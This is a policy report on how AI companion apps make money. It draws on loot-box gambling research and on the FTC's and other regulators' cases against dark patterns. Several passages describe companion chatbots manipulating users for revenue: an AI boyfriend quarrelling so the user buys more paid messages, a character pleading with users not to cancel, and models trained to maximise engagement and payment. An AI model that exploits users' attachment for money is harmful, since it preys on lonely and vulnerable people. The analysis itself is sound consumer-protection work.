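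The same caution applies to reports of benefit. In the survey of student Replika users, 30 people (3%) wrote without prompting that the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Their accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't show what would have happened without the app, and a survey can't include anyone who has died.

### Money

These studies provide no good evidence on how much companion users spend, or how many spend more than they can afford. For example, the $700,000 that Linky took in one month could have come from 70,000 people who paid $10 each or from 700 people who paid $1,000 each. The first case would look like an ordinary entertainment business, while the second would raise serious questions about dependence and debt.

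Reported spending in individual cases ranges from a Kindroid user's $40 to the $10,000 one man spent in a virtual-girlfriend app, but these cases don't establish how common heavy spending is. Whether even $10,000 is ruinous depends on the person's finances.

A useful study would combine payment records with information about income, attachment and later regret. It would report how much revenue comes from the top 1% of users and whether those users try and fail to set limits. Companies and app stores already hold these records, and the FTC could use its inquiry into companion products to require the companies to hand theirs over.

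### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares companions that earn money in different ways, which would be the most direct test of whether monetizing attachment harms users. Kirk and colleagues came closest, but they changed the chatbot's behaviour themselves instead of observing what a company with a given incentive would build.

Existing apps would be hard to compare because they attract different people. Someone who pays per message on a romance app may already be lonelier than someone who uses a free wellness app. Randomly assigning users of the same chatbot to a flat fee or a coin system would show how pricing affects spending, but not how the chatbot changes in response to the incentive.

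A better experiment would train two versions of the same model. One would learn from what keeps users active and paying, and the other from users' judgements, some weeks later, of whether the conversations had been good for them. Researchers would randomly assign adults to the two versions and follow them for at least several months, measuring spending, human contact, distress and attempts to quit. The experiment would also need a group without a companion, since both versions might help or harm people.

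*Living with AI Companions* surveyed only Character.AI users, from September 2024 to May 2026. Character.AI added advertisements and in-app purchases during that period, but it also changed its models and safety rules. To separate the effect of the new revenue sources, researchers would have needed to survey similar users of an app that kept its old business model.

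## What loot-box research shows about harm

Researchers know far more about spending on loot boxes than about spending on companion apps. Since 2018 they have surveyed thousands of players, followed some of them over time and, in one case, obtained a game's complete payment records. Much of this research is about whether the people who spend the most have gambling problems.

### How a loot box works

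About 80% of the highest-grossing games in Western countries sell loot boxes, according to *Widespread Suspected Illegal Advertising of Paid Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games* (2026). A player typically buys virtual coins, spends them on a box and watches an animation reveal a random item, such as a costume or a stronger weapon. The coins obscure the price, as they do in companion apps. Some games give the box away and charge for the key (Close and Lloyd, *Lifting the Lid on Loot-Boxes*).

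Suppose a player wants an item that has a 1% chance of being in each $2 box. On average, it takes 100 boxes (1 ÷ 0.01), or $200, to get it. But many players will pay much more, because the chance of still not having the item after *n* boxes is 0.99ⁿ.

| Boxes opened | Money spent | Chance of still lacking the item |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | $138 | 50% |
| 100 | $200 | 37% |
| 200 | $400 | 13% |
| 300 | $600 | 5% |

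Earlier failures don't improve the odds. Someone who has spent $400 without success can still expect to pay another $200.

Unpredictable rewards encourage people to keep trying. In the 1950s the psychologist B. F. Skinner found that animals learned an action better and repeated it more when it produced food only sometimes, at random. Slot machines work on the same principle, called a variable-ratio schedule. Close and Lloyd point out that random rewards aren't inherently harmful, since Pac-Man used them too. Loot boxes differ because the player pays for each attempt.

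Many games also hide the exact odds. In *What drives demand for loot boxes?*, Cordes, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Werner (2024) tested the effect of hiding them by asking people how much they would pay for simple lotteries. One lottery had a 1% chance of 100 coins, a 9% chance of 10 coins and a 90% chance of nothing, so a ticket was worth 1.9 coins on average. Some participants learned only that they had a 10% chance of winning something. People told only this tend to assume that both prizes are equally likely, which would make the ticket worth 5.5 coins.

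Hiding the odds in this way raised what people would pay by about 45%. Showing people the five best results from 400 draws had a similar effect, even though they knew how the researchers had chosen those results. Some games similarly announce other players' rare wins. Together, the two tactics doubled what people would pay. This is good evidence that a lottery's design can cause overspending, although these lotteries paid money and were not part of a game.

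### The link with problem gambling

*Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018), a survey of 7,422 adult players, started much of this research. The survey asked players about their spending and included a standard nine-question gambling scale, with questions such as whether they had borrowed money or sold anything to gamble. Scores run from 0 to 27, and 8 or more counts as problem gambling.

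Players without gambling problems typically spent between $1 and $10 a month on loot boxes, while problem gamblers spent between $20 and $40. A player's gambling category accounted for about 5.4% of the variation in loot-box spending but only 0.4% of the variation in spending on other in-game items. If problem gamblers simply spent more on everything, the two percentages should have been closer.

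The survey had only 104 problem gamblers, and its Reddit advertisements told people that it was about loot boxes and gambling, which could have attracted players with strong feelings on the subject. But *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2019) surveyed 1,172 players who did not know the aim and found almost the same figure, 5.1%. *Adolescents and loot boxes* (Zendle, Meyer and Over, 2019) found a figure of 12% among 1,155 players aged 16 to 18.

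Garea, Drummond and colleagues combined 15 studies with 16,229 participants in *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Problem Gambling, Excessive Gaming and Loot Box*. They found an average correlation of 0.26 between loot-box spending and gambling symptoms, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Another review, *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* (2021), found 0.27, but the two reviews cover many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

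A correlation of 0.26 is a small effect, since it means gambling symptoms account for about 7% of the variation in spending. Spending $20 to $40 a month would also not ruin most people. Zendle and Cairns reply that the link is about as strong as the one between problem gambling and alcohol dependence, which clinicians take seriously. An average can also hide a few people who spend far more than they can afford.

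The American games industry's ratings board has compared loot boxes to baseball cards. Xiao, Zendle and colleagues (2025), in *Card pack and loot box spending are both positively correlated*, tested a similar comparison on 1,961 people who play card games. Spending on physical card packs had a correlation of 0.15 with problem gambling, compared with 0.31 for loot boxes. For digital card packs, a type of loot box, the correlation was 0.19. So random contents probably don't explain the whole link, and some loot boxes may be riskier than others.

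The link does not appear in every study. In 2026, *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk* reported a correlation of only 0.06 between gambling problems and spending on gacha games, which sell characters or items through random draws. That result could easily be due to chance. The results of the 15 studies that Garea and colleagues combined also varied much more than chance would explain, so the combined correlation of 0.26 is a poor guide to any particular game.

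### Whether loot boxes lead to gambling

Loot boxes might lead people to gamble, people with gambling problems might be drawn to loot boxes, or something else, such as a taste for risk, might cause both. Wardle and Zendle (2021) tried to account for the third possibility in *Loot Boxes, Gambling, and Problem Gambling Among Young People*, a survey of 3,549 people in Britain aged 16 to 24. The link between loot boxes and problem gambling remained after they adjusted for impulsivity and other differences. *Loot box engagement*, a review that includes this survey, reports that 16.9% of loot-box buyers were problem gamblers, compared with 3.7% of everyone surveyed.

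Following people over time can show which behaviour came first. In a 2023 study by Gabriel Brooks and Luke Clark, young adults who did not gamble were more likely to be gambling six months later if they had spent more on loot boxes. Spending on items with known contents did not predict this.

*A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) tried to repeat the result in British Columbia. Only 54 non-gamblers completed the second survey, and seven of them had begun to gamble. Each doubling of loot-box spending was associated with 31% higher odds of gambling, but with so few cases this could easily have been chance. When the researchers included the 2023 study's results in their analysis, the increase was 27% and the evidence was moderately strong. Much of that evidence comes from the earlier study, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

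The same study found clearer evidence that people who spent more on loot boxes later spent more on gambling. But the researchers classed people as non-gamblers if they said they didn't "currently" gamble, and 35 of the original 83 had gambled before. Some of the seven may therefore have been returning to gambling.

The evidence is more consistent for teenagers than for adults. *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder* (2025) reviewed five studies that followed adolescents, and in all of them early exposure to things like loot boxes, virtual currencies or gambling advertisements predicted later gambling problems. Of four studies of adults, two found this link and two did not. Because several of these studies looked at more than loot boxes, they can't establish how much loot boxes contributed.

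Some evidence also suggests that loot boxes attract people who already have gambling problems. When *Heroes of the Storm* stopped selling loot boxes, problem gamblers spent less in the game, according to *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed*. The study was small, though, and the result did not hold up under every statistical test.

Garea and colleagues argue that the link between loot-box spending and problem gambling is a concern whichever way it runs, because loot boxes either worsen gambling problems or take a disproportionate amount of money from people who already have them. This is a good answer to the objection that gamblers are just drawn to loot boxes. It is less convincing if a taste for risk explains both the spending and the gambling, since someone who enjoys risk may be able to afford loot boxes and not regret buying them. The direction of the link also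 affects what a ban would achieve. Banning loot boxes would prevent harm if they create new gamblers, but existing problem gamblers might take their money to a casino instead.

### Who pays for loot boxes

Close and Lloyd combined six surveys covering 7,767 loot-box buyers. The 5% who spent more than about $100 a month provided around half of the revenue, and almost a third of these heavy spenders were problem gamblers. People with higher incomes did not spend more.

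If the problem gamblers in that top group spent as much as the others in it, they provided about a sixth of all loot-box revenue but made up less than 2% of buyers. Most of the revenue still came from people who did not score as problem gamblers on the scale.

*Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026), a newer survey of Austrian schoolchildren, similarly found that the top 10% of 818 paying players accounted for 61.4% of spending. The 3.9% with a probable gambling disorder accounted for 14.7% of spending, nearly four times their share of the group. Heavy spenders did not come from richer families. The survey covered every kind of in-game purchase, so the researchers suggest that rules aimed only at loot boxes could miss part of the problem.

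All of these figures rely on people's memories of what they spent. Auer and Griffiths (2016), in *Self-Reported Losses Versus Actual Losses in Online Gambling*, compared 1,335 online gamblers' estimates of their losses with their account records. The two were correlated, but people who had lost more tended to be less accurate. In *Electronic Gaming Machine Consumers’ Understanding of Past & Future Spending* (2025), only four of 153 people came within 10% of what they had spent in the past month.

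Amano and Simonov (2024), in *What Makes Players Pay?*, avoided this problem by using the full records of 2.5 million players of a mobile puzzle game. Just 1.5% of players provided 90% of the revenue, nearly all of it from loot boxes. This concentration looks more extreme than the survey figures partly because it counts the many players who never pay.

Amano and Simonov also used the records to test the industry's claim that people buy loot boxes because the contents make the game more enjoyable. Boxes in this game contained characters that helped players get through difficult stages. Ordinary players played more after they drew a rare character, but heavy spenders who already had strong characters hardly changed their behaviour. They estimated that ordinary players got almost 90% of the boxes' value from how useful the contents were in the game, while heavy spenders got 97% from the act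 of opening them.

So the industry's account seems right for most players in this game but wrong for the few who account for nearly all the spending. But these estimates can't distinguish harmless excitement from compulsion. The records contain no gambling scores, and the surveys that include them lack reliable spending data. A study with both would give a much better estimate of how much revenue comes from people with gambling problems.

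### Money people can't spare

Players who buy loot boxes mostly don't feel worse than other players, though they might be expected to if loot boxes did serious harm to many players. In *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing* (2022), buyers had about twice the average gambling score of players who bought none, but their well-being was almost identical. Xiao and colleagues also found no link between spending and poor mental health.

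Spending $50 a month is harder on a student than on a surgeon. *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress* (2025) reanalysed two earlier data sets and measured spending as a share of disposable income. By that measure, people who spent more were more distressed. Fewer than 1% had spent more than their entire disposable income, according to Scimex's *Some players are spending more on loot boxes than they can afford*. The distress could have come before the spending, but the result shows that dollar amounts alone can miss the people most likely to be in trouble.

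### How companion apps compare

| | Loot boxes | Companion apps |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can count | Every paid draw | Subscriptions and coin purchases, but not the emotional pressure behind them |
| Odds | A percentage that the company knows, even if it hides it | No equivalent |
| Measure of harm | A standard gambling scale | No agreed scale |
| Revenue from the heaviest spenders | About half from 5% of buyers in surveys, and 90% from 1.5% of players in one game | Unknown |
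| Randomized trials of effects on users | Rare | Several, lasting up to a few weeks |

Loot-box research has better data on money than companion AI research, but weaker evidence of cause and effect. Most loot-box studies can only compare people who chose to spend different amounts, whereas Kirk and colleagues could randomly assign people to warmer or colder chatbots.

Pressure from an AI companion is harder to measure than pressure from a loot box because it has no set odds. When the woman using BIMOBIMO quarrelled with her AI boyfriend, she couldn't know how many paid messages it would take to make up, just as a player can't know how many boxes it will take to get an item. But a game company sets the item's 1% chance, and a regulator could ask for that figure. The length of a quarrel depends on what the model and the user write, so the companion company may not know it either.

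The comparison with loot boxes is closest for companion apps that sell coins, gifts or extra messages with no spending limit, since an app that charges only a flat fee can't depend on a few huge spenders.

Even good payment data would be harder to interpret for companion apps than for loot boxes. Nobody suggests that loot boxes relieve problem gambling, so it is worrying when much of their revenue comes from problem gamblers. A companion app that earned most of its money from lonely people might be exploiting them, but it might also be helping them.

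Researchers could get around part of this difficulty by adapting Zendle and Cairns's comparison between loot boxes and other purchases. They could ask several thousand users of one companion app how much they spend on things tied to the relationship, such as gifts and higher intimacy levels, and how much on ordinary features, such as longer replies. If users who had tried and failed to cut back spent much more than other users on the relationship but not on ordinary features, that would be evidence that the app earns money from dependence. Such a survey would be cheap, since Zendle and Cairns found their 7,422 players by posting 29 links on Reddit. The researchers should check at least some answers against payment records.

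## How loot-box rules have worked

Governments acted on loot boxes without waiting for researchers to settle whether they lead people into gambling. Belgium declared them illegal gambling, China made companies publish the odds, Australia changed its age ratings, and consumer authorities in the United States and Europe objected to confusing prices. Leon Xiao, who researches video game law at City University of Hong Kong, has checked in many places whether companies obeyed the rules and found that they often didn't. Xiao wrote or co-wrote most of the research on compliance, so there is little independent work to compare it with.

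### A ban that most games ignored

In 2018 Belgium's gambling regulator, the Belgian Gaming Commission, decided that paid loot boxes already counted as gambling under existing law and threatened to prosecute companies that sold them, according to Xiao (2023) in *Breaking Ban*. A company could legally sell them with a licence, but no company can get one, as Xiao explained in Queen Mary University of London's *Study claims country-wide loot box ban isn't practically achievable*.

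Nintendo, Electronic Arts, Valve and Psyonix stopped selling loot boxes in Belgium, according to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*. But Xiao reports in *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work* that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games on the Belgian App Store still sold them for real money.

That share is about the same as in Western countries generally, so the ban seems to have barely changed what Belgian iPhone users could buy. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different samples and neither measures how much Belgians spent. Some of the money EA and the others gave up may have gone to competitors that ignored the regulator.

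Belgium's justice minister accepted Xiao's findings in August 2022. In December 2024 the Gaming Commission, the country's gambling regulator, conceded that the ban had "proved difficult to enforce" and concluded that banning paid random items was not desirable. A month later, a court in Antwerp ruled in a case against Apple that paid loot boxes are illegal in Belgium. The court also sent questions to the EU's Court of Justice, but the parties settled before the EU court could answer, and the ban remains in place. Xiao follows the dispute in *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*.

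One researcher checked 100 games, so finding violations was probably not the main obstacle. Acting on them takes more people, because a regulator has to build a case against each company, often one based abroad, and start again when new games come out.

### What counts as gambling

Gambling laws generally apply when someone pays for a chance to win something of value. Courts have disagreed about whether loot boxes fit.

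The Dutch gambling regulator penalized EA over the random player packs in its football games, but the country's highest administrative court annulled the penalty in 2022. The court regarded the packs as part of a larger game of skill, not a separate game of chance. Xiao and Declerck (2023), in *Paid Video Game Loot Boxes Are Not Gambling Under Dutch Gambling Regulation?*, describe the ruling as shifting the goalposts. Austria's Supreme Court also decided that the loot boxes in EA's football games are not gambling, according to Carcasole's February 2026 update in *Brazil’s President Signs Ban On Loot Boxes Aimed at U-18s Into Law*. The same packs would be illegal in Belgium under the Antwerp court's reading.

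In the United States, private lawsuits have repeatedly failed over whether a virtual item is a "thing of value", according to National Law Review's *New York Targets Valve's Loot Boxes as Illegal Gambling* (2026). Trellis' *New York Attorney General Sues Valve Over Loot Box Gambling Allegations* cites *Mai v. Supercell*, in which a federal court found that players could use their items only inside the games and could not cash them out. In 2022 a federal appeals court also rejected a consumer-protection claim against Valve, noting that Washington State's courts and lawmakers had not classified loot boxes as gambling.

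On February 25, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Valve in state court and called the company's loot boxes "quintessential gambling", according to Reuters' *New York sues video game developer Valve* (2026). The "thing of value" argument is stronger here than it was against Supercell, because players of Valve's *Counter-Strike* can sell many of their items to one another.

Valve asked the court in May to dismiss the case. According to PC Gamer's *Valve asks New York court to dismiss Counter-Strike lawsuit*, the company argues that its items have "subjective and aesthetic value" like baseball cards. It also warns that New York's definition could cover Pokémon cards and McDonald's Happy Meals, Insider Gaming's *Valve Cites Pokémon Cards, Happy Meals, and Labubus as Potential Collateral Damage* reports. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

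In April, a federal judge in Seattle merged three proposed class actions against Valve (Law360, *Flauto et al v. Valve Corporation*). The court may also have to decide whether Valve's loot boxes are illegal gambling if the players have the right to sue under a Washington law on gambling losses, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York and Washington take on the final boss of loot boxes*.

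Valve has a point about definitions. If gambling includes every purchase with random contents, it includes card packs, which are only about half as strongly linked to problem gambling as loot boxes are. But if the prize must have resale value, the law doesn't cover games whose items can't be resold, even though players can spend just as much on them.

Both definitions exclude most of what companion apps sell. Someone who buys a coat for their companion knows exactly what they are getting, and the pressure to buy it comes from the relationship. Gambling law would therefore do little unless the app sold coats through random draws.

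### Brazil's ban for minors

Brazil avoided the argument about gambling by regulating loot boxes through a law on children's online safety. Article 20 bans them in games aimed at minors or likely to attract them, according to Machado Meyer's *Factsheet ECA Digital*. Brazil enacted the law in September 2025, and the ban took effect in March 2026. The data protection authority, the ANPD, is responsible for enforcing it, according to the Brazilian government's *Eca Digital (English)* (2026).

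Riot Games, which makes *League of Legends*, raised its minimum age in Brazil to 18 that month, according to *Riot Games, Valve among companies ordered to pay almost $60m in Brazil*. A company can comply this way without removing any loot boxes, but how well this protects minors depends on its age checks. Character.AI made a similar choice when it barred under-18s from open-ended chats and left the product in place for adults.

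On June 9, 2026, a children's court in Brasília ordered Riot, Apple, Microsoft, Tencent, Valve and other companies to pay damages for exposing minors to loot boxes. 9to5Mac puts the total at R$298 million (about $58.7 million), with Apple, Microsoft and Tencent each owing R$50 million. Icy Veins' *Blizzard Fined $3.5 Million in Brazil Over Loot Boxes Sold to Minors* puts it at R$333 million. The companies must also compensate affected minors who come forward. According to Sheep Esports, Riot can still appeal.

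The court found that Brazil's constitution, its older child-protection statute and its consumer code already protected children from this kind of selling, so it did not rely on the new ban. That reasoning could matter more for companion apps than the ban does, because it concerns the commercial exploitation of children and doesn't depend on a definition of loot boxes. The ruling also applies to Apple and Google, and it is easier for a regulator to hold their two app stores responsible than to pursue hundreds of developers.

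### Publishing the odds

China was the first country to require companies by law to publish loot-box odds. *Gaming the system* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues, 2021) found loot boxes in 91 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there and called compliance with the rule "suboptimal". The rule left companies some freedom over how to present the odds, and many put them where players would have trouble finding them.

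Where a company publishes the odds can matter as much as whether it publishes them. In lottery experiments by Cordes and colleagues, hiding the odds raised what people would pay by about 45%. Suppose that someone who knows a game's odds spends $100 on loot boxes and someone who doesn't spends $145. Average spending would fall from $145 to $100 if every player saw the published odds, but only to $140.50 if one in ten did.

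A percentage can also be hard to use, because few players would work out from it how much they are likely to spend before they win. In *Probability disclosures are not enough*, Xiao and Newall (2022) argue that companies should make the rewards themselves less complex.

Checking published odds from outside is also expensive. An inspector who opened 1,000 boxes with a claimed 1% chance of winning would expect ten wins, but anywhere from about four to sixteen would be unsurprising. At $2 a box, the test would cost $2,000, and the inspector could still miss a company that had overstated the odds by a third. The regulator would do better to demand the company's records.

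Britain's previous Conservative government chose to try industry self-regulation before legislation, according to Xiao and Lund's *Assessing compliance with UK loot box industry self-regulation*. They tracked how companies on Apple's App Store put the industry's principles into practice. The published version, retitled *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, reports that companies could ignore the principles with little risk because nobody was enforcing them.

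British advertising rules also require companies to disclose loot boxes, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces these rules. But when Xiao examined social media advertisements for popular games with loot boxes in September 2023, more than 93% did not mention the loot boxes. The ASA then upheld four complaints. In 2026 it issued a notice covering games' listings on the Apple and Google app stores, where companies must disclose loot boxes before people buy or download a game. The ASA planned to start monitoring the listings itself on May 26, according to Lewis Silkin's *New tough measures brought in by the ASA on advertising loot boxes* (2026). Monitoring should catch more violations than waiting for complaints about individual advertisements.

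South Korea's experience suggests that enforcement makes a difference. Xiao and Solip's *Better than industry self-regulation* (2025) found that mobile games complied better with the country's new, actively enforced disclosure law than companies had with voluntary rules. Players may still learn little, though, as TechXplore's *South Korea's loot box law shows strong results* (2025) describes them as "still left in the dark". Huang, Xiao and Xiong's *Warning! Poor Compliance with Loot Box Probability Disclosure and Warning Regulations* found poor compliance in Taiwan, which also has binding rules. A law alone evidently does not ensure compliance, although the two countries may differ in more than enforcement.

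Companion apps have no odds to publish, but they could show other numbers, such as how much a user has spent this month. The loot-box studies suggest putting that total on the payment screen, because few people will look for it in a settings menu. Even a prominent total would not remove the emotional pressure of a quarrel like the one on BIMOBIMO.

### Age ratings

Since September 2024, Australia has required a rating of at least M, meaning not recommended for children under 15, for games with paid loot boxes. Games with simulated gambling, such as casino games played for virtual chips, must be rated R18+, which legally restricts them to adults. A year later, Hardwick, Egliston and colleagues checked the 100 top-grossing mobile games across the Apple and Google stores and found widespread non-compliance (*Loot boxes are still rife in kids' mobile games*, 2025).

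The same researchers put the maximum penalty for mislabelling a game at about $6,000, which a game that takes in $1 million a year earns in just over two days. The Australian rules also exempt older games until their makers add loot boxes or change the existing ones. Since a successful mobile game can earn money for years, the exemption covers some of the games that children are most likely to play.

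GIES Weekly (2026) reported in *Loot Boxes Get PEGI 16* that PEGI, the European ratings system, planned to give games with loot boxes a minimum rating of 16 from summer 2026. Xiao (2026) argues in *PEGI's loot box rule changes are welcome, but they should be retrospective* that the changes should also cover older games.

Exempting existing products would be an even worse idea for companion apps. A company can replace the model behind a character overnight while the app keeps its name, store listing and rating, so a rule that applied only to new apps would let the company make an old companion much clingier without a new assessment. The rating would also have to reflect how the characters behave, which is harder to determine than whether a shop sells random items.

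Even an accurate rating mostly gives parents information, which doesn't help those who never look at it. Australia's M rating is only a recommendation, so a twelve-year-old there can lawfully play a correctly labelled game with loot boxes.

### Prices and parental consent

*Genshin Impact* is a free game whose players pay for random draws to win powerful characters. In 2025 its maker, HoYoverse, agreed to pay $20 million to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC alleged that the company had unlawfully collected children's data, misled players about prices and odds, and sold loot boxes to children and teenagers in an unfair way. According to the complaint, some children had spent hundreds or even thousands of dollars trying to win the best characters.

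Much of the complaint concerns virtual currency. Players had to buy one currency in bundles and exchange it several times, in unusual denominations, before they could open a box. This hides the price. Suppose 1,000 gems cost $15 and a box costs 160 gems. The player has to work out that each box costs $2.40. The bundle is enough for six boxes and leaves 40 gems, worth 60 cents, which are useless unless the player buys more.

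The settlement prohibits HoYoverse from selling loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent. The company may not sell boxes for virtual currency unless players can also buy them directly with real money. It must disclose the odds and the exchange rates, and it may not misrepresent the boxes' odds, prices or features.

*A Kids Privacy Adventure*, by the American games industry's ratings board (ESRB), calls the FTC's settlement with HoYoverse "groundbreaking", though it treats the children's privacy charge as in line with other recent cases. The restrictions on loot boxes are more unusual. Many lawsuits have failed on the question of whether loot boxes are gambling, but the FTC did not need to show that they are. It alleged that HoYoverse had misled people about what they were paying for and treated young players unfairly.

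The settlement binds only HoYoverse, and because the company settled, no court tested the FTC's arguments at trial. All five commissioners voted to send the case to the Department of Justice, but two of them, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from three of its five counts. Adults can still spend as much as they like. Similar terms would still have allowed the $10,000 that one man spent on a virtual girlfriend, as long as the app had been honest about its prices.

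European authorities have made similar demands of the whole games industry. On March 21, 2025, the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Network, which brings together national consumer authorities, published *Key Principles on In-Game Virtual Currencies* (2025). The Dutch and Norwegian consumer authorities led the drafting, according to the European Commission. Under the principles, companies should show the price of in-game purchases in real money and not hide it behind several currencies. They also shouldn't sell coins in bundles that don't match item prices, as Arthur Cox's *EU Consumer Protection* (2025) summarizes.

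The principles interpret existing law, so their force depends on whether the authorities have read it correctly. The network considers spending coins someone has paid for to be a purchase, with the same legal protections as spending euros. Two industry groups, Video Games Europe and the European Game Developers Federation, accused it of inventing new legal theories. The law firm Reed Smith describes one dispute over whether coins represent money or are themselves digital content. If they are content, a company can argue that the sale ends when the player receives the coins and that spending them is just part of the game.

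On the day it published the principles, the network also opened a case against the maker of *Star Stable*, a horse-riding game. The company had a month to respond and propose changes, according to Agence Europe's *Video games, Consumer Protection Cooperation Network launches action against Star Stable Entertainment*. General rules don't guarantee compliance. Xiao (2025) found in *Failing to protect the online consumer* that games complied poorly with earlier Dutch guidelines on loot boxes and consumer protection. But violations of pricing rules are at least easy to prove, since a screenshot of the shop is often enough.

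### Applying these rules to companion apps

The European reasoning about coins could apply with little change to companion apps that sell virtual currency. Other loot-box rules carry over less well.

| Rule | Checking it in a game | Checking it in a companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Show prices in real money | Open the shop | Open the shop |
| Get a parent's consent for purchases | Try to buy something from a child's account | The same test |
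| Publish the odds | Find the odds and compare them with company records | Nothing to check unless the app sells random items |
| Remove a banned feature | Look for paid random draws | Possible for a feature such as paid intimacy levels |
| Don't exploit attachment to sell things | Rarely relevant | Read many long conversations and judge their effect |

The last rule comes closest to addressing the central problem with companion apps, but it would be the hardest to enforce. Two inspectors could read the same quarrel on BIMOBIMO and disagree about whether it was manipulative. Belgium's regulator struggled to enforce a ban on something anyone can see in a shop, and it would have had far more trouble with one that required its staff to interpret private conversations.

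A pricing rule could still reduce the harm from such a quarrel. If BIMOBIMO had to show the price of each extra message in real money, the woman would at least know what every apology cost. A monthly spending limit she set in advance would do more, because it would still apply when she was upset. Neither rule would require a regulator to decide whether her boyfriend's anger was manipulative. But they would do little for someone on a flat $9.99 subscription, who already knows the price and may keep paying because the companion pleads with them not to leave.

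## What dark-pattern enforcement can reach

Regulators have acted against many dark patterns besides confusing prices. In the United States, the FTC has brought cases over misleading buttons, accidental enrolments, exhausting cancellation pages and messages that falsely suggest someone is interested in the user. Nearly all of these cases settled. A settlement shows what a regulator was prepared to allege and what a company agreed to pay, but not whether a court would have found the practice illegal.

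### Charges without consent

The simplest cases involve people who paid without meaning to. The FTC alleged that the buttons in *Fortnite*, an online game made by Epic Games, were so confusing and inconsistent that a player could buy something with one mistaken press. Children could make purchases without a parent's consent, and Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. The privacy group EPIC, which has no connection to the game company, notes in *FTC Announces $520 Million in Penalties for Fortnite Game Maker* that Epic Games employees had raised concerns and many customers had complained.

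The FTC alleged that it was unfair to charge people without their "express informed consent". These facts fit the unfairness test well because the injury is a charge on a player's card, players can't easily avoid a button that does something unexpected, and accidental costume purchases benefit hardly anyone.

Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds and a separate $275 million penalty over children's privacy. The order bars Epic from charging people through dark patterns or without their affirmative consent, and from locking out customers who dispute a charge. Epic must also make it as simple to cancel a charge as it was to start it, according to Venable's *Ready, Aim, Fire* (2022).

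A companion app that charged coins when a user tapped to accept a character's gift could face a similar case. But the woman on BIMOBIMO knew she was paying for more messages. To apply the Epic theory to her case, the FTC would have to argue that consent given during a quarrel isn't real consent, and the *Fortnite* case doesn't go nearly that far.

### The law on online subscriptions

Most subscriptions renew until the customer cancels. Lawyers call this a negative option because the seller treats silence as permission to charge. The main federal statute on negative options is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010. Congress passed it after a Senate investigation into membership clubs that got shoppers' card numbers from other retailers, a trade worth more than $1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*).

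ROSCA bans that transfer of card numbers and requires online sellers to disclose the important terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent to the charge, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. Card networks also have their own rules. Visa, for example, requires a cancellation link at least seven days before a free trial turns into a paid plan.

ROSCA also makes it easier for the FTC to obtain money. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not get refunds under the part of the FTC Act it had usually relied on in federal court. A ROSCA violation gives the agency another way to seek refunds and also allows civil penalties. The statute covers a companion app's monthly plan but not one-off purchases of coins.

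The largest ROSCA case so far concerned Amazon's Prime membership. The FTC alleged that Amazon enrolled millions of people without their consent through confusing screens and deliberately made cancelling difficult. One button for declining Prime read "No, I don't want Free Shipping", so declining the subscription seemed to mean turning down a benefit.

Amazon's internal documents gave the FTC unusually good evidence. In one, someone described "subscription driving" as "a bit of a shady world", and in another, someone called leading people into unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". According to National Law Review, the FTC also alleged that Amazon "slowed, avoided, and even undid" improvements to the cancellation process because they would hurt its profits. Outsiders could use screenshots to show that the process was long, but they would need internal documents like these to show that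 Amazon knew and had a financial reason to leave it that way.

Shortly before trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that the court also rejected Amazon's argument that the statute was too vague. Amazon settled on the fourth day of the trial, in September 2025, and agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million people, about $43 each.

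Amazon must now provide a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the price and renewal terms during enrolment, and let people cancel by the same method they used to sign up. The order binds two executives for three years. PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations* reports that Amazon said it and its executives had "always followed the law".

A similar case against a companion app could start with evidence like Rauh and colleagues' recordings. But a ROSCA case based on cancellation screens might miss Nomi, even though its character pleaded the most insistently.

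### The rule that a court struck down

ROSCA requires a "simple" way to cancel but doesn't describe one in detail. The FTC tried to be more specific in October 2024, when it voted three to two to adopt the "click to cancel" rule. The rule would have covered subscriptions sold in any medium and required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. The agency said it was receiving nearly 70 complaints a day about recurring charges, up from 42 a day in 2021.

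On July 8, 2025, six days before companies had to comply, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down the FTC's click-to-cancel rule. The FTC had not published a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives, which it must do when a proposed rule would affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated by Federal Appeals Court* (2025) quotes the judges as writing that they "certainly do not endorse the use of unfair and deceptive practices" in subscriptions. They objected to the procedure and did not decide that the FTC lacked the power to issue such a rule.

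The ruling restored the original 1973 rule, which covers only plans like old book clubs, where the seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer refuses. ROSCA still applies, and the FTC has continued to use it. Mufarrige (2026), who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* that the agency was suing Uber and the gym chain LA Fitness, among others. Mufarrige opposes economy-wide rules but supports narrow ones based on strong evidence.

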